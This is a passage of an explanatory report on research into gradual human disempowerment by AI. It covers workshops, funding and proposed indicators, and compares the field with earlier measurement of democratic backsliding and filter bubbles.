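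Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, recorded MacInnes's conclusion as holding "under sufficiently competitive conditions", and couldn't tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. Patell's argument partly clarifies what "sufficiently" means. Researchers could now specify in the drift claim how many rivals a state must have before competition harms its citizens, and historians could compare states that faced one rival with states that faced many.

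### What came of Douglas's project list?

Douglas's list, posted in May 2025, was the first attempt to recruit people for this kind of work. He thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours, and he promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans he received. By his last update he had received seven, and there is no public record of what became of them.

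Douglas called work on indicators "the project I most wish I could personally do", but said he was making no effort to do it. The table sets some projects from his list beside related work. Much of that work began independently, so it doesn't show that the list had an effect.

| Project | Related work | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the main counterarguments | Davidson's notes and the replies to them | An account of the conditions under which each argument holds |
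| Study historical parallels | MacInnes and Dafoe on competition and welfare | Cases that follow influence through several societal systems at once |
| Find indicators | Proposed indices from Kim and colleagues and from Sahoo | Measured values |
| Study how AI affects its users | Sharma and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | Studies that follow people for months |
| Simulate societies of AI agents | Experiments on conventions among agents | Evidence about how people would respond |
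| Build a formal theory of civilisation | RAND's model of voting bodies | A model that covers an economy or a culture |

Data have accumulated fastest on how AI affects its users, which researchers can study with chat logs and online participants. Progress is slower where researchers would need cooperation from governments or agreement on what to measure.

### Who does the work, and who pays for it?

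The field has met regularly. After the workshop in July 2025, the organisers announced a second in San Diego for December and a third in Berkeley for May 2026. All six of the 2025 paper's authors organised one of these three workshops or were due to speak at one. According to Schaeffer's notes, Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit organised the July meeting. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* includes Turan in the draft programme of the second, and *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* lists Krueger among the speakers for the third. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, also hosted a workshop on science and society after AGI in April 2026.

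Not all the speakers were proponents of the gradual disempowerment argument. They included economists, political scientists and Paul Christiano, whose talk had the hopeful title "A typical, reasonably-good future". The two announcements listed economics, politics and culture after AGI as themes, but not measurement, although in July 2025 Anna Yelizarova, who leads the Windfall Trust, spoke about what evidence might show where the economy is heading.

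After the post-AGI workshop, Duvenaud wished that he and his colleagues had asked the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones, which would also have shown outsiders how undeveloped the thinking was. He feared the workshop would make people think experts had the problem under control. He thought the best plan anyone had offered was still to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes the larger aim as building a new field of research.

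Few organisations work on gradual disempowerment. In May 2026, Collins listed four that worked on the risk or at least noted it. Two of them, the AI Objectives Institute and the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, have links to the original paper's authors. For the other two, he quoted only general warnings about human enfeeblement. In *Gradual disempowerment*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours says it wants more people to help clarify the problem, but that it is unclear what anyone could do about it.

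Some newcomers arrive through mentoring schemes. Sahoo, for example, wrote the policy myopia paper as a fellow of a scheme in Cambridge, and thanked the company Martian and two individuals for financial support. The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute supported the first workshop. No large funder seems to have a programme dedicated to gradual disempowerment. Anthropic produced the largest empirical study, which examined its own product, and nobody outside the company could have produced it. If the field depends on AI companies for its data, it will learn most about what those companies choose to examine.

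By these tests, the work is still mostly commentary, although research on how AI affects individual users has begun to accumulate. More researchers and better funding would not be enough to change that, because people can argue about a broad warning for decades without measuring it. Two earlier warnings show what happens when researchers do measure one.

### Democratic backsliding: when two measures disagree

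Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of democracy by elected governments. The best-known evidence of a worldwide decline comes from V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to score countries. V-Dem reported in 2023 that the average person lived with a level of democracy last seen in 1986.

The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng asked whether events that anyone can count showed the same decline as expert scores. They looked at measures such as how often incumbents lose elections, how large the winners' margins are, and whether leaders evade term limits, and found little evidence of global backsliding over the previous decade. They did not deny that individual countries had declined, but suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps because of news coverage, and might be giving lower scores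 for the same conduct.

V-Dem's researchers replied that modern autocrats often keep the visible rules but tilt elections in ways that counts miss. They tested their data for growing pessimism among the expert raters and reported no evidence of it. The exchange did not settle whether democracy was declining worldwide, but each side had to state what its measure could miss, and V-Dem had to check its experts' judgments.

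A disempowerment index would face the same choice between counts and expert judgement. A count of human directors is easy to game, while experts who read alarming news about AI may lower their scores even if nothing has changed. Its builders could check for this by asking experts to score the same invented organisation every year. If its score fell, the experts' standards would have changed. V-Dem already uses invented cases to compare how strict its experts are.

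Metaculus took a third route with its Democracy Threat Index, which combines forecasts about specific events. One question is whether a party will keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election in 2026, and 86 people had put the chance at 3.5% when Astral Codex Ten described it in *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*. Readers can see every question, and no small group of experts sets the scores. The index had 153 questions at the time, while Metaculus's own list gives 40. Adding or removing questions can move the index without any change in democracy. Turan's platform could produce a disempowerment index in the same way, but only from events that can be described precisely in advance.

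### The filter bubble: when the fear becomes smaller

In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser warned that personalised search results and news feeds would enclose people in a "filter bubble" of information they already agreed with. This claim was easier to test than gradual disempowerment because researchers could compare what people see with what they would have seen without personalisation.

In a 2015 study of 10 million American Facebook users who had stated their politics, Eytan Bakshy and two colleagues at the company found that the news feed's ranking reduced the opposing political news people saw by roughly 5% to 8%, and that people's own choices mattered more. For three months around the 2020 election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content that more than 23,000 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. The change had no measurable effect on the users' political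 attitudes.

These results did not show that algorithms are harmless. The experiments lasted only three months and required the cooperation of Meta, Facebook's owner. Other researchers later pointed out that Facebook had temporarily changed its ranking system during one of the related experiments, which complicates that experiment's results. Still, the experiments made the original fear smaller and more precise. Researchers now pay more attention to the minority of people who seek out extreme content, and to what they choose for themselves.

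Supporters of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis should accept that research could narrow it, as happened with the filter-bubble hypothesis. Studies might find that people who rely on AI rarely lose influence except in a few settings, such as welfare claims that nobody reviews. That narrower claim would be more useful to a regulator. AI researchers may also lose an advantage that the filter-bubble studies had. In 2020 Facebook could still change the feed for some users and compare them with the rest, but if nearly everyone comes to use AI all day, researchers will have no comparison group of people who don't.

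### What has to start now

Two studies show why records of how people work without AI are the most urgent to collect. The study of Polish clinics could detect a possible loss of skill only because the clinics had records from before they introduced AI. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which proposes that AI entrenches people's opinions by learning them and repeating them back, also depended on older records. It found sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of what ChatGPT users wrote about after new versions of the underlying model appeared, which it could detect only by comparison with conversations from before each release. The cause of the drops is uncertain because different people may have used the new versions.

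*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that most current studies examine people's intentions, willingness or reported use, and rarely observe whether people rely on AI in decisions that matter. Researchers looking back in five years could not use a 2026 survey about trust in AI to learn how well the respondents had made decisions without it.

Some baselines can wait because researchers can reconstruct them later. *Women's Political Empowerment* (Sundström, Paxton and colleagues, 2015) presents a global index covering every year from 1900 to 2012. Long afterwards, researchers can still look up who could vote and who sat in parliament, and they could reconstruct much of the economic record from tax returns, payrolls and company accounts. Expert scores given decades later need more caution, for the reason Little and Meng raised.

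| Researchers could reconstruct it later | Somebody has to record it now |
|---|---|
| Who held office, and what the law said | How well officials decide without AI |
| Wages, taxes and hiring | How long a team needs to take a task back |
| Published articles, songs and laws | What people wanted before they asked an AI system |
| Which decisions claimants appealed, if offices keep the files | How often reviewers catch planted errors |

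Recording how well people work without AI would take little staff time. Suppose 200 benefits officials each decide 50 old cases without AI, at 20 minutes a case. This takes about 3,300 hours in total, or two years of work for one person. The 10,000 decisions would be enough to detect a later fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%, even if officials differ somewhat in skill. The agency would keep the cases and the agreed answers sealed, and give the same cases to a similar group five years later. It would have to choose cases under rules that seldom change, or teach the later group the old rules. Otherwise, changes in the law would explain part of any difference.

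The most ambitious item on Douglas's list is a formal theory of how a civilisation and its members shape each other, which could explain, for example, why the United States Constitution does not lead to centralised power. He thinks giving citizens more power is not a complete answer, because institutions also shape what citizens want and vote for. He would like a "friendly Leviathan", a state that is neither too strong nor absent. His best guess is that aligned early AGI will have to work out the theory, though he thinks it can't hurt to try in advance.

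He also expects that finding the theory could be destabilising and might set off a scramble for power, so he would prefer this to happen while people still have a decent amount of influence, which is a reason not to wait too long. People would also need to be able to check any theory an AI system produced. Researchers could prepare by building small theories of a single town council or company and testing them against what it does.
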